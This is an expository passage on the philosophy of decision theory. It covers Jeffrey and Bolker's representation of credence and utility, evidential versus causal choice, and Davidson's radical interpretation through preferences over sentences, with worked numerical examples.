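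Dividing the tautology into equal parts shows roughly how an observer can get numbers from Anna's ranking. Suppose he can divide it into four exclusive propositions, all of which she ranks level with it and any two of which pass the test for equal credence. Each then has credence ¼. Finer divisions give him a scale for measuring her credence in any other proposition that she ranks level with the tautology. He can make a similar scale at any other level of her ranking, but the test works only for propositions that she ranks equally. To compare credences across levels, he needs the averaging formula, which requires utilities.

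### What the conditions leave out

Density is a familiar quotient of measures from physics. A piece of rock's density is its mass divided by its volume, and both quantities add when separate pieces are combined. Suppose all the parts of a large rock are ranked by density. Combining two separate parts of different density gives a whole whose density lies between theirs, as averaging requires. One can test whether two equally dense parts have the same volume by adding the same third part, of a different density, to each and checking whether the results are equally dense. The ranking meets all four conditions if the rock is treated as infinitely divisible.

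Nobody would conclude that the rock has beliefs. The conditions involve only a ranking and the operations "not", "and" and "or". "Exclusive" and "stronger" are definable from these, since two propositions are exclusive when joining them by "and" gives the contradiction, and one is stronger than another when it implies the other. The ranked items therefore need not be propositions. Rabinowicz observes that the conditions apply to any set of entities on which the Boolean operations are definable.

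Davidson used this generality when he replaced propositions with sentences. The rock example shows its drawback. An observer who finds that a ranking meets the conditions has learned something about its structure, but he still needs a reason to regard it as a ranking by preference, and therefore to interpret P as belief and V / P as value.

### The same preferences with different beliefs

Someone who could compare densities, but couldn't weigh anything or measure its volume, would be unable to work the volumes out. Suppose he replaced the volume of every part by its volume plus half its mass, in some suitable units. Mass divided by this new quantity would rank the parts exactly as density does. Bolker's uniqueness theorem establishes the corresponding fact about preferences. Credences P′ and utilities U′ represent the same preferences as P and U exactly when there are four numbers *a*, *b*,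 *c* and *d* such that

U′ = (*a* × U + *b*) / (*c* × U + *d*) and P′ = P × (*c* × U + *d*).

The numbers have to meet three requirements:

- *ad* − *bc* is greater than 0, which keeps the order of preference the same.
- *c* × U + *d* equals 1 for the tautology, which keeps the credence in it at 1.
- *c* × U + *d* is greater than 0 for every proposition in the ranking, which keeps all credences positive.

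The change from U to U′ is a *fractional linear transformation*. When *c* is 0, it is like a conversion between temperature scales, and the credences stay the same. Other values of *c* change the credences too. Rabinowicz notes that the proof of uniqueness, unlike the proof of existence, doesn't require the algebra to be atomless and complete.

Suppose the tautology has utility 0, and set *a* = 1, *b* = 0, *c* = ½ and *d* = 1. Then U′ = U / (1 + U/2) and P′ = P × (1 + U/2). Let A be the proposition that tomorrow will be dry, with credence ½ and utility 1, so rain has credence ½ and utility −1. The credence in A becomes ½ × 1½ = ¾, and the credence in rain becomes ½ × ½ = ¼. With the earlier figures for drizzle and a downpour, the whole ranking looks like this.

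| Tomorrow | P | U | P′ | U′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dry | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| no downpour | 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.975 | 0.36 |
| dry or a downpour | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.775 | 0.19 |
| rain or no rain | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| drizzle | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.225 | −0.67 |
| rain | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | −2 |
| downpour | 0.2 | −1.75 | 0.025 | −14 |

Both assignments put the seven propositions in the same order. On one, Anna thinks rain is as likely as not and moderately dislikes a downpour. On the other, she is fairly confident of a dry day and dreads a downpour, but gives it only one chance in forty. As in the umbrella case, the differences in probability and desirability offset each other, but here both assignments are consistent with every preference she has.

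A bet on a box of chocolates helped to separate belief from desire in the umbrella case, but it can't do so here. Jeffrey can express something similar as the proposition that either it rains and Anna gets chocolates or it stays dry and she doesn't. But both assignments put this proposition in the same place in her ranking, as they do every other proposition. The bet helped only because the observer assumed that the chocolates were worth as much to Anna on a wet day as on a dry one. If that assumption is true on one assignment, it is generally false on the other, because the transformation stretches some parts of the utility scale more than others.

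The transformation works only if every proposition, however specific, has a utility above −2. Otherwise 1 + U/2 and the resulting credence would be zero or negative for some proposition. The extremes of a person's preferences therefore limit how far an observer can shift that person's credences. If Anna's utilities get arbitrarily close to 2 and −2 without reaching them, *c* can be anything from −½ to ½, and her credence in a dry day can be anything from ¼ to ¾. If some propositions have utility 30 and others −30, *c* must lie between −1/30 and 1/30, so her credence in a dry day is between about 0.48 and 0.52.

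Some features of Anna's credences are the same on every assignment. A proposition that she ranks level with the tautology keeps its credence, because its utility is 0 and the multiplier is 1. Two propositions that she ranks level with each other have the same multiplier, so the ratio of their credences stays the same. But whether rain is more likely than not may depend on the assignment. Broome reports Bolker's and Jeffrey's explanation that their theory leaves more open than its rivals because the rivals start from a richer body of preferences, which includes preferences about gambles that the agent may think causally impossible.

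### Evidence and independence

The indeterminacy also affects which propositions count as evidence for others. Two propositions *p* and *q* are probabilistically independent when the credence in both equals the product of the credences in each, so learning one does not change the credence in the other.

Suppose there are four equally likely cases: *p* and *q* are both true, only *p* is, only *q* is, or neither is. Let their utilities be 1, 0, 0 and −1. The credences in *p* and *q* are each ½, and the credence that both are true is ¼, so *p* and *q* are independent. The same transformation, with *c* = ½, changes the credences in the four cases to 0.375, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.125. The credences in *p* and *q* are then each 0.625, but the credence that both are true is 0.375, which is less than their product of about 0.391. Learning *p* therefore lowers the credence in *q* from 0.625 to 0.6.

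For any *c*, not only ½, the product of the credences in *p* and *q* exceeds the credence in both by *c*²/16, so *p* and *q* are independent only when *c* is 0. Rabinowicz reports a general result by the philosopher Isaac Levi: if two propositions are independent on one assignment that fits the agent's preferences, they are dependent on infinitely many others that fit equally well. He concludes that an observer who has only her preferences can't test whether she treats two propositions as independent. Davidson's first attempt to find the word for "neither ... nor" in an unknown language needed such a test.

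Rabinowicz states the result slightly too strongly. Suppose *p* is neutral in Ramsey's sense, like a coin landing heads, and *q* is something Anna cares about. The four cases are again equally likely, but the utility is 1 if *q* is true and −1 if it is false. With *c* = ½, the credence in *q* rises to ¾ and that in *p* stays at ½, while the credence in both is 3/8, the product of the two. *p* and *q* remain independent on every admissible assignment. This exception won't help an interpreter much, because he needs to know about the many pairs in which both propositions matter to the agent.

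### When credences become unique

Raising the upper limit of Anna's utilities and reducing the lower one narrows the range of her possible credences. If her utilities have no upper or lower limit, *c* must be 0, because any other value would make some credence negative. Her credences are then unique, and only the zero and unit of her utilities remain arbitrary.

Most decision theories rule out unlimited utilities because of the St. Petersburg paradox. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and pays a prize with utility 2 if that is the first toss, 4 if it is the second, 8 if it is the third, and so on. Each of the infinitely many possible outcomes adds 1 to the game's expected utility, which is therefore infinite. Broome explains that Jeffrey's theory escapes the paradox because nobody can construct this game within it. Each proposition already has a credence, so one can't assign ½ to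 one prize and ¼ to the next at will.

A utility scale that is unlimited in only one direction has no such effect, and needn't mean that the agent wants or fears anything to an extraordinary degree. If Anna's utilities approach −2 without reaching it, the transformation in the weather example turns them into utilities with no lower limit, and her preferences stay the same. A scale that is unlimited in both directions can't be turned into a limited one, so the preferences behind it must have some special feature. Broome complains that neither Bolker nor Jeffrey says clearly what that feature is. Such preferences cannot include a best or a worst proposition, but the same is true of some preferences with limited scales, and he finds Jeffrey's full condition opaque. An observer also always has a finite list of preferences, and any finite list that fits an unlimited scale will fit a limited one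 too.

One alternative is to add evidence other than preferences, namely judgments about which of two propositions is more likely. Steele and Stefánsson (2015), in *Notes to Decision Theory*, cite a 1964 result by C. Villegas. If two probability functions on the kind of infinite, atomless domain that Bolker uses agree about which of any two propositions is more likely, they are the same function. So an observer who knew all of Anna's judgments of this kind would know her credences exactly. Adding these judgments means giving up on inferring beliefs from preferences alone.

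Bradley still works from preferences but extends them to conditional prospects, such as the prospect that the trip to the seaside will be off if it rains tomorrow. With further axioms and some technical assumptions, the credences become unique and the utilities are fixed except for the choice of zero and unit. On Bradley's account, Savage's and Jeffrey's theories are parts of one larger theory, with Savage's covering conditional prospects and Jeffrey's covering ordinary propositions. But Bradley, like Ramsey, assumes a supply of neutral propositions believed to degree one half, which Jeffrey did not need, and his conditionals don't obey all the usual Boolean laws.

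### Value and choice

The best-known objection to Jeffrey's theory comes from causal decision theorists, who hold that a choice should depend on what an act would cause. Broome discusses it using an example from David Lewis, in which Anna and her twin must each act nice or nasty without knowing what the other will do. Each cares only about her own payoff.

| Anna's payoff | Twin acts nice | Twin acts nasty |
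|---|---|---|
| Anna acts nice | 5 | 0 |
| Anna acts nasty | 7 | 1 |

The twins think very much alike, so suppose Anna is 90% confident that her twin will do whatever she does. Acting nice then has utility 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5, and acting nasty has utility 0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.6, so on Jeffrey's theory she prefers to act nice. Acting nice is good evidence that her twin will act nice, but her act has no influence on her twin's, and she gets more by acting nasty whatever her twin does. Most people think that she ought to act nasty, and that the theory wrongly treats evidence as if it were a cause.

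Broome describes a similar case without twins, in which a government is deciding whether to expand the money supply and the public has probably predicted its decision. If the government expands it, the likely result is inflation, and if it doesn't, the likely result is no change, so Jeffrey's theory ranks not expanding higher. Yet expanding gives a better result whatever the public expects. If the public expects no expansion, expanding increases employment, while not expanding changes nothing. If the public expects expansion, expanding leads to inflation, while not expanding leads to a depression.

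Broome accepts that this may be a serious weakness in a theory of decision, but argues that it isn't one in a theory of valuation. If Anna learned that she would act nice, she would have good reason to be pleased, because her twin would probably do the same. In this sense it would be better if she acted nice, even though she ought to act nasty. Broome distinguishes two senses of "prefer". In the decisional sense she prefers what she ought to choose, and in the valuational sense she prefers what it would be better to have true. Jeffrey's theory describes the valuational sense, and Broome adds that causal decision theory can't represent it.

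The reply convincingly defends the theory's consistency, but it makes the evidence harder to collect. If Anna is rational by the causal theorist's standards, she acts nasty while preferring, in Jeffrey's sense, that she act nice. An observer who inferred that preference from her choice would get her preference ranking wrong and so calculate the wrong credences and utilities. In the umbrella case the two senses of preference agree, because taking an umbrella is no evidence about the weather. An observer can rely on choices wherever the two senses agree, but to know where they agree he has to know something about what Anna thinks her acts are evidence for.

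Recent defenders of Jeffrey separate how to describe a person's beliefs and values from what she should choose. One can state a causal rule for choosing within Jeffrey's framework by adding an account of what acts bring about, so these defenders recommend the framework on other grounds. Jeffrey's theory treats Anna's beliefs about her own actions, such as that she will probably forget her umbrella, as credences like any others. It also doesn't require her to rank things that she considers impossible. Savage requires preferences over every assignment of outcomes to states, including one on which rain brings a nuclear war and a dry day brings an alien invasion. A follower of Savage can accommodate Anna's beliefs about her own actions by defining states broadly enough to include facts about what she will do, but Anna must still rank the strange assignments.

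Critics have also asked why anyone needs Bolker's theorem, with its demanding assumptions, when one could take the laws of probability and the averaging formula as axioms and derive preferences from them. That is simpler for someone who only wants to state what rational credences and utilities are like. But an observer trying to find out what Anna believes and values can't start with her credences and utilities, and Bolker's theorem lets him start with her preferences.

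## 1973 to 1980: from propositions to sentences as data

Bolker's theorem lets an observer start with Anna's preferences between propositions. But Davidson argued that an observer who did not yet know what she believes, values and means could not have this evidence.

### Why preferences between propositions come too late

His argument has four steps.

1. Evidence for a theory has to be something an observer can identify before he has the theory.
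2. To identify a preference between two propositions, he has to identify their contents and distinguish them from similar ones. For example, he has to know whether Anna wants to meet the mayor or to meet her neighbour.
3. People mostly find out such contents by understanding what others say.
4. To understand what others say, one has to know a good deal about what they believe.

An observer who doesn't know Anna's beliefs therefore can't use her preferences between propositions to discover them.

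Davidson objected to evidence that is as subtle and hard to identify as the facts it is meant to support. He raised the same objection to explaining an utterance's meaning by the speaker's detailed intentions. A buyer who can tell that a farmer intends him to believe that a pig is fat, and not that it is healthy or a bargain, already knows most of what he wanted the explanation to tell him. The difficulty is greatest in decision theory, where the options are often complicated. Flaten (2020), in *Toward a formal representation of radical interpretation*, quotes a 1974 paper in which Davidson thought it unreasonable to attribute preferences among complex options to people whose speech one can't interpret.

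### Could behavior show which propositions Anna prefers?

The weakest step is the claim that people learn contents mostly from speech. Someone who identifies propositions with sets of possible worlds might reject it. On that view, the observer only has to know which worlds Anna would rather be in, not which words or concepts she uses, and perhaps her behavior shows him this. For example, a dog that scratches at the door apparently prefers the worlds in which it is outside, and we can learn this without interpreting speech.

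This view removes some distinctions that the observer would otherwise have to make. "Anna will meet the mayor" and "The mayor will meet Anna" are true in the same worlds, so the observer needn't ask which of them she has in mind. But even if the mayor is Anna's neighbour, he might not have been, so "Anna will meet the mayor" and "Anna will meet her neighbour" are true in different worlds. If Anna crosses the street to shake the man's hand, the observer can't tell which of these two propositions she wanted to be true.

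The observer could wait until the town elects someone else and see whom she visits then. If she goes to the town hall, she may want to meet the mayor, whoever that is, or she may want to meet this particular man and not have heard that he lost the election. The observer can't tell which without knowing what she believes, so the umbrella problem returns even though the propositions are only sets of worlds.

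Davidson's discussion of animals supports this doubt. In his example, an experimenter trains an octopus to choose a W, and it then chooses a V. The experimenter may call this a mistake, but the octopus may equally have learned to choose a kind of shape that includes both. Whatever it does will conform to some rule. Davidson concludes that creatures without language have no beliefs or desires, which many people would deny. The weaker point that many different contents fit the same behavior is enough for the case against propositions as evidence.

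Behavior without speech also reveals too few preferences. The earlier test of whether Anna thinks Ben is equally likely to come by train or by bus used her ranking of "Ben will come by train or not at all" and "Ben will come by bus or not at all". It is hard to think of anything she could do without words that would show which she prefers, and Bolker's theorem requires a great many such preferences.

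A defender of the possible-worlds view could reply that everything Anna does, and would do in other circumstances, settles how she ranks every set of worlds. Even if that is true, the observer has to infer her ranking from her behavior, partly by guessing at her beliefs, so he cannot use it as the evidence he starts from. The reply works for simple preferences like the dog's, but not for the ones the theorem needs.

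### From assent to holding true

Davidson took his alternative from the American philosopher W. V. Quine. In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist who has to translate a completely unknown language. The linguist's evidence is which sentences speakers assent to or dissent from, and which events prompt them to do so. If a man assents to a sentence whenever it is raining and dissents whenever it is dry, the linguist can guess that the sentence means that it is raining.

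According to Rabinowicz, Davidson changed Quine's evidence in two ways. He linked assent to events that speaker and interpreter can both observe, such as rain, rather than to the stimulation of the speaker's nerve endings. He was also willing to record a state of mind, where Quine had recorded only outward behavior. In papers of 1973 and 1974 he used the attitude of *holding true*. A speaker usually holds true a sentence he assents to, but he can assent insincerely or hold a sentence true without saying anything.

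Flaten quotes Davidson's reasons for choosing this attitude. An interpreter can often tell that someone holds a sentence true without knowing what it means. Truth is also a single property, whereas every utterance has its own meaning. An observer who wanted to record Anna's beliefs directly would have to distinguish the belief that it will drizzle from the belief that it will pour, and likewise for everything else she can believe. If he records which sentences she holds true, he has to recognise only one attitude, and he can tell the sentences apart by their sound or spelling.

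The interpreter cannot infer what Anna believes from the record until he knows what her sentences mean, so he still has to separate belief from meaning.

### From holding true to preferring true

Davidson said in 1974 that interpreters should ultimately use a different attitude, the preference that one sentence rather than another be true. The proposal came partly from Jeffrey. Flaten quotes Davidson acknowledging that Jeffrey had already said the objects of preference could be sentences instead of propositions. Jeffrey assumed that the agent and the theorist understood the sentences in the same way, and Davidson dropped that assumption. He worked out the proposal in a 1978 lecture, which he published in 1980.

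The main reason for the change was that an interpreter has to know what a speaker counts as evidence for what. The interpreter can fairly easily connect a sentence such as "It is raining" with events that both of them can see. A sentence about next year's harvest or the causes of an illness is harder to connect with such events, and its meaning depends heavily on what the speaker would count for or against it. Evidential connections also help with simple sentences. In Davidson's example, the interpreter provisionally takes one sentence to mean that there is a patter on the roof and another to mean that it is raining. If he is right, the speaker should become more confident of the second sentence on coming to hold the first true.

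A record of which sentences someone holds true often doesn't show what she treats as evidence. Suppose Anna can't see outside. Her credence in "It is raining" rises from 0.3 to 0.6 when she hears a faint patter, which might be a squirrel. She didn't hold the sentence true before and may not hold it true now, so the record may not change. An interpreter who knew her credences would see that the patter counted as evidence for rain, and roughly how strongly.

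The interpreter can't observe credences directly, however, and Davidson thought that even the speaker usually can't determine them by introspection. But Ramsey and Jeffrey had shown how to derive credences from preferences, so if the interpreter knew Anna's preferences between sentences, he could derive her credences in them. The proposal therefore combines decision theory, which lacked a way to find out what the options mean to the agent, with the theory of meaning, which lacked degrees of belief.

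Davidson also thought that holding a sentence true has no direct connection with action, whereas preference does, because people try to bring about what they prefer. Preference also reflects what people value.

Davidson preferred to begin with two attitudes to the same sentence. Anna can believe "It will rain" to be true and also want it to be true, and the interpreter can study both attitudes without first finding her word for "good". He rejected the alternative of starting with sentences she holds true about what is good, such as "It would be good if it rained". He thought this encourages one of two mistakes: treating desire as a belief about what is good, or denying that sentences about what is good are true or false, which separates their meaning from that of every other sentence.

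These are good reasons to add preferences to the evidence, but not obviously to exclude which sentences people hold true. Rabinowicz points out that holding a sentence true involves no more knowledge of its meaning than preferring it true, and that an interpreter with both kinds of evidence could identify the expressions for "not" and "and" much more easily. He suggests that Davidson may have found a single kind of evidence more elegant, or may have doubted that people hold sentences true in a yes-or-no way.

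That doubt has some basis. Someone who holds each of three sentences true should presumably also hold their conjunction true. But if the sentences are independent and her credence in each is 0.9, her credence in the conjunction is about 0.73. An interpreter who equated holding true with a credence of at least 0.8 would conclude that she held each sentence true but not the conjunction. The relation between holding true and credence is therefore unclear, which is a reason to be cautious in combining the two kinds of evidence, but hardly a reason to ignore one of them.

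### What it is to prefer a sentence true

Davidson's basic attitude relates an agent to two sentences at a given time. Anna *prefers true* the first sentence to the second if she would rather the first were true than the second. The sentences have to mean something to her, but the interpreter doesn't need to know what they mean.

How much an agent wants a sentence to be true depends on what the agent already believes. Davidson, following Jeffrey, gives the example "I am not struck by a meteor before I finish this paragraph". He would hate to be struck, but learning that this sentence is true would give him little satisfaction, because he is already almost sure of it. Suppose his credence that a meteor will strike him is 0.001, being struck has utility −1000, and a tautology has utility 0. By the averaging formula, the utility of not being struck is 0.001 × 1000 / 0.999, or about 1. Davidson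 describes the utility of a sentence as a measure of what someone would pay to be certain that it is true. He adds that desire does not apply to sentences whose truth value the agent already knows for certain, so it makes no sense to prefer that yesterday had been sunny.

Preferring one sentence true rather than another is an extensional relation, for the same reason that holding a sentence true is. If Anna has such a preference, she has it however anyone describes the two sentences.

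Davidson nevertheless calls preferring true a psychological concept, "and a pretty complicated one", and denies that anyone could define it in physical terms. In a 1984 essay he describes the evidence as still intensional, because it involves the concept of desiring a sentence to be true. This seems to conflict with his claim that the relation is extensional, but in Rabinowicz's terms the attitude is intentional (directed at sentences) without being intensional.

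This works only if the attitude depends on Anna's understanding of the sentence. Suppose a friend tells her that a sealed envelope contains a sentence whose truth would make her rich. She wants the sentence in the envelope to be true. The sentence is "Anna's uncle has died", which she very much wants to be false. If both reports described the same attitude, replacing one description of the sentence with the other would make a true report false, and the attitude would not be extensional. Davidson has to exclude the wish about the envelope and count only preferences she has because of what the sentence means to her.

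He also has to hold the meaning fixed, because Anna's attitude concerns the truth of the sentence with the meaning it now has for her. If everyone began to use "pour" to mean "be sunny", then "It will pour tomorrow" might be true even if tomorrow were dry, but that isn't what Anna fears when she fears that the sentence is true.

### Does this already assume knowledge of meaning?

Both restrictions mention meaning, but they require only that each sentence have *some* meaning for Anna and that she prefer one to the other because of it. The interpreter can know this without knowing what any particular sentence means, as a traveller can know that a notice on a gate is a warning without being able to read it. Davidson acknowledges that preferring true depends on what the agent takes the sentences to mean, as well as on her credences and values. He needs the interpreter to be able to record the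 preferences before separating these three influences.

It is harder to say whether the interpreter could *find out* which sentence a speaker prefers true without interpreting her. It helps to separate what the evidence contains from how someone comes to have it, as Gross (2012) does in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*. He is answering the philosophers Ernie Lepore and Kirk Ludwig, who objected that an interpreter has to rely on his own perceptual experiences to know how a speaker behaves, and so has to apply concepts such as belief and experience to himself before he can collect any evidence. Gross replies that the evidence mustn't contain those concepts, but the interpreter may use them in collecting it. He suggests that, for Davidson's purposes, it might not matter if the interpreter were born with the evidence or got it from a god.

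How much this helps depends on which of Davidson's claims is in question. One is that all the facts about Anna's preferences between sentences, together with facts about her surroundings, determine what she believes, values and means. How anyone learned those facts does not matter to this claim. Another is that someone could, in principle, come to understand her from scratch. Nobody could do this if the only way to discover which sentence she prefers true were to ask her and understand her answer, even though the record of her preferences mentioned no meanings. The second claim therefore needs an account of how to detect her preferences without already understanding her words.

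### Equivalent sentences and the three stages

An interpreter who replaces propositions with sentences needs one condition that Bolker and Jeffrey didn't. "It will pour" and "It is not the case that it will not pour" express the same proposition, so in Jeffrey's theory they have the same place in Anna's ranking. As sentences they are separate items, and the four earlier conditions allow her to prefer one to the other. Rabinowicz gives the extra condition that the agent must be indifferent between two sentences if the truth-functional connectives alone guarantee that they have the same truth value.

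The condition applies, for example, to "Ben will come" and "Ben will come, or Ben will come and it will snow". These are true in exactly the same cases, because the added clause is true only if Ben comes. A tired listener who hates snow might still react badly to the second sentence, and Davidson concedes that such theories strictly hold only of perfect logicians. But the condition doesn't require Anna to know any facts about the world. Even if the mayor is her neighbour, she can rank "I will meet the mayor" above "I will meet my neighbour", because their connectives don't guarantee that the two sentences have the same truth value.

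Given this condition, the procedure has three stages. The table shows them for one sentence, S, which in fact means that it will drizzle tomorrow, and uses the same numbers as before.

| Stage | What the interpreter tries to find | What he then knows about S |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the connectives | which expressions mean "not", "and" and "or" | which sentence is the negation of S, and which compounds contain S |
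| 2. Derive the numbers | a credence and a utility for every sentence | Anna's credence in S is 0.3 and its utility is −0.5 |
| 3. Assign contents | what every sentence means | S means that it will drizzle, so she thinks drizzle 30% likely and would be sorry about it |

He has to start with the connectives because the Bolker-Jeffrey constraints use them. Averaging, for instance, concerns the place of "A or B" in the ranking, and he can't check it until he knows which of Anna's compound sentences is the disjunction of A and B. By Bolker's uniqueness theorem, other credences and utilities may fit as well as the ones he assigns in the second stage.

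After the second stage, the interpreter may know that Anna is fairly doubtful about S and wouldn't want it to be true, but not whether S is about the weather or the price of bread. He can't work that out from her preferences alone. In the third stage, Davidson adds information about the events that cause her preferences, and so her credences, to change. If her credence in a sentence rises to nearly 1 whenever coffee is ready and falls when it isn't, the interpreter can guess what the sentence means. Once he understands the sentences, he knows her beliefs and desires without further inference, because he already knows how confident she is of each sentence and how much she wants it to be true.

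In a 1995 essay, Davidson calls this procedure the official story and contrasts it with an unofficial one. In practice, interpreters never have enough evidence to follow the official procedure, but they always have other evidence, including many assumptions about what people usually want, believe and mean.

### The same words with different contents

Davidson uses sentences as labels because, he says, they are "at least as finely individuated as propositions". If so, an interpreter who keeps different sentences apart will never confuse two contents. The claim holds where different sentences express the same proposition, but it fails where one sentence expresses several propositions.

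Anna and Ben may both prefer "I will win the prize" to be true rather than "I will not win the prize", but she wants Anna to win and he wants Ben to win. "It will rain tomorrow" also concerns a different day depending on when Anna says it. Flaten reports that in 1973 Davidson proposed treating truth as relative to a speaker and a time. The interpreter can treat preferences the same way by studying one person and dating every preference he records. He then doesn't need to know which of that person's words mean "I" or "tomorrow".

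This creates a problem because, strictly, each ranking now describes Anna at a single time, and nobody can record thousands of preferences at once. If the interpreter takes a week, he has to assume that her attitudes have stayed much the same and that the passing days haven't changed what her sentences are about. He can't avoid the problem by ignoring sentences whose truth changes over time, because he needs them in the third stage. "It is raining" is easy to connect with rain because it is true at some times and false at others.

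Ambiguity is harder to deal with, since the speaker and the time may both stay the same. Suppose Anna would most like to go to the river bank, then the library, and least of all the bank where she owes money. She prefers "I will go to the bank" to "I will go to the library" just after reading a sentence about fishing, but prefers the second after reading one about debt. The interpreter, who doesn't understand any of these sentences, sees her reverse a preference within a minute. An ambiguous word can even make a true sentence look like a contradiction. "I will go to the bank and I will not go to the bank" is true if she goes to the river bank and not to the bank where she owes money.

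The interpreter could make Anna's preferences consistent by treating the string as two sentences that happen to be spelled alike. But if he may split a sentence whenever her preferences conflict, he can make almost any set of preferences look consistent, and he would learn nothing from finding them so. Splitting is reasonable only where it makes many other preferences fit as well, for instance if she reverses every comparison involving that string after hearing about fishing. Each label in his records must therefore be a string that has one meaning for Anna throughout, and he has to assume this about each string until her preferences give him reason to doubt it.

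### Detecting the preference

Rabinowicz complains that Davidson never explains how an interpreter could test which of two sentences someone prefers true. Showing a speaker two cards and seeing which she takes worked at Stanford because the experimenter had explained the game and could pay out. A radical interpreter doesn't understand the speaker's language, so he can't explain the choice to her or make the sentence she chooses true. She may not realise that he is asking what she wants, and may pick the sentence she thinks more likely or finds easier to read.

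The interpreter might instead watch how the speaker reacts to news. If someone she trusts tells her different things on different days, he can compare how pleased she looks each time. This fits Jeffrey's notion of utility fairly well, since people react little to news they were already sure of. But it covers only the sentences that someone happens to tell her. He also has to assume that she believes what she hears, and that she is smiling because of the news and not because of the person who told her.

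Davidson acknowledged in a 2001 essay that an interpreter would have to devise some method of detection. He didn't think this was a serious difficulty, because if the first method were wrong, "the theory will yield nothing intelligible". He compared the interpreter to someone who measures lengths with an elastic band, soon gets results that aren't transitive, and looks for a better instrument. Davidson had already argued in *The Folly of Trying to Define Truth* (1996) that nobody can demand precise instructions in advance for applying such a theory, and that people look for a method of application while they revise and test the theory. He thought a more complex theory makes this task easier, because more complex patterns are harder to find by accident.

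Some mistakes would become apparent. Suppose Anna chooses the sentence she thinks more likely, and the interpreter records her choices as preferences. Her credences are 0.3 in drizzle, 0.2 in a downpour and 0.5 in rain, which is the disjunction of the two, so he ranks rain above both. That violates averaging, which requires a disjunction of two exclusive sentences to rank between them. If she instead chooses the shorter sentence, he will record a preference for "It will pour" over "It is not the case that it will not pour", which violates the condition that equivalent sentences rank equally.

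But a systematic mistake can also leave the pattern intact. Suppose Anna pushes away the card whose sentence she would rather have true, perhaps because people in her country indicate a choice that way, and the interpreter thinks she is rejecting it. He then records her ranking in reverse. Her utilities for drizzle, rain and a downpour are −0.5, −1 and −1.75, but he ranks the three as if they were 0.5, 1 and 1.75, with rain still in the middle. The Bolker-Jeffrey constraints all treat "above" and "below" alike, so the reversed ranking satisfies them too, and it yields the same credences with the opposite utilities.

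The interpreter could therefore complete the first two stages without noticing anything wrong. Because the credences are right, he might even interpret her sentences about the weather correctly. He would discover only then that she apparently hopes for illness, debt and bad weather, and dreads their opposites. Davidson would have him reject this result, because the principle of charity requires an interpreter to find a speaker's basic values much like his own. Davidson's reply to the detection problem therefore relies on the whole theory, including this principle, because the structure of the preferences isn't enough by itself.

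Even when the pattern breaks down, the interpreter can't tell from the breakdown alone what went wrong. The method of detection may be at fault, Anna may be inconsistent, as some of the Stanford subjects were, or one of her words may be ambiguous. Davidson expects to find rational patterns in people only with some "fitting and fudging", so a few violations are no reason to abandon a method. The interpreter also can't look for violations of averaging until he has found Anna's word for "or". If he has taken her word for "and" to mean "or", rational preferences may look irrational.

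## 1978 to 2002: finding "not" and "and" from preferences alone

In the first of the three stages, the interpreter looks for Anna's expressions for "not", "and" and "or". He can't ask her what they are, and he doesn't know any of her beliefs yet, so he has to identify the expressions from the ranking alone.

Davidson tried three ways of doing this between 1978 and 1980. Each time he assumed that the interpreter could already recognise Anna's sentences and had noticed an expression that joins two of them into one. Here *p* ∘ *q* stands for the compound of *p* and *q* formed with this unknown expression. He looked for a pattern of preferences that would occur only if ∘ had one particular meaning. Rabinowicz later reconstructed the three attempts, partly from what Davidson told him.

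One connective can be enough, because every truth-functional connective can be defined from "neither ... nor" (the Peirce arrow) alone, or from "not both" (the Sheffer stroke) alone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Sheffer Stroke* reports that Bertrand Russell and Ludwig Wittgenstein hailed this as a landmark discovery.

### "Neither ... nor"

Davidson proposed his first test in summer 1978 at a seminar in Kirchberg, Austria. Under this test, ∘ means "neither ... nor" if, for all sentences *p* and *q*, Anna prefers *p* to *q* exactly when she prefers *q* ∘ *q* to *p* ∘ *p*. If ∘ has this meaning, then *p* ∘ *p* means "neither *p* nor *p*", which is "not *p*". "And" follows from this, since "*p* and *q*" is true exactly when neither "not *p*" nor "not *q*" is.

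The test assumes that someone who prefers *p* to *q* also prefers "not *q*" to "not *p*". This ignores how likely the two sentences are. Suppose Anna has entered a prize draw and applied for a better job. She would rather win the draw than get the job. But she hardly expects to win, so "I will not win the draw" would barely disappoint her, while "I will not get the job" would disappoint her a lot. She therefore prefers not winning to not getting the job, contrary to the assumption.

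The averaging formula explains why. If a tautology has utility 0, then

U(not *p*) = −U(*p*) × P(*p*) / P(not *p*).

The more likely a good thing is, the worse it is to learn that it won't happen.

Davidson saw that the principle does not hold in general. He thought it held for probabilistically independent sentences, and that someone could probably devise a way to detect independence from preferences. As Levi's result suggests, preferences alone generally can't reveal independence. Levi proposed that the interpreter could use his own beliefs and values, together with the principle of charity, to narrow down Anna's credences. Rabinowicz doubts that this helps so early, because charity applies when the interpreter assigns contents to sentences, and he doesn't yet have numbers for them. Rabinowicz concedes that trouble at that later stage might lead the interpreter to revise his account of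 the connectives.

This dispute matters less than it seems, because the test would fail even with independence. Let *p* be "I will win the draw" and *q* be "I will get the job", and suppose the job would add nothing to Anna's happiness if she won the draw.

| Case | Credence | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| She wins and gets the job | 0.05 | 1 |
| She only wins | 0.05 | 1 |
| She only gets the job | 0.45 | 4/9 |
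| Neither | 0.45 | −2/3 |

Her credence is 0.1 in winning and 0.5 in getting the job. Her credence in both is 0.05, the product of the two, so *p* and *q* are independent. The utilities are:

- U(*p*) = 1
- U(*q*) = (0.05 + 0.2) / 0.5 = 0.5
- U(not *p*) = (0.2 − 0.3) / 0.9 = −1/9
- U(not *q*) = (0.05 − 0.3) / 0.5 = −0.5

Anna prefers *p* to *q* and "not *p*" to "not *q*", so the principle fails. It would be guaranteed to hold if *p* and *q* were equally likely, because P(*p*) / P(not *p*) would then equal P(*q*) / P(not *q*). But Jeffrey's test for equal credence uses disjunctions, and the interpreter doesn't yet know Anna's word for "or".

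Rabinowicz points out a second flaw. The test only uses compounds of a sentence with itself, and "not both *p* and *p*" means "not *p*", just as "neither *p* nor *p*" does. So even a corrected version could not distinguish "neither ... nor" from "not both".

### "Either ... or, but not both"

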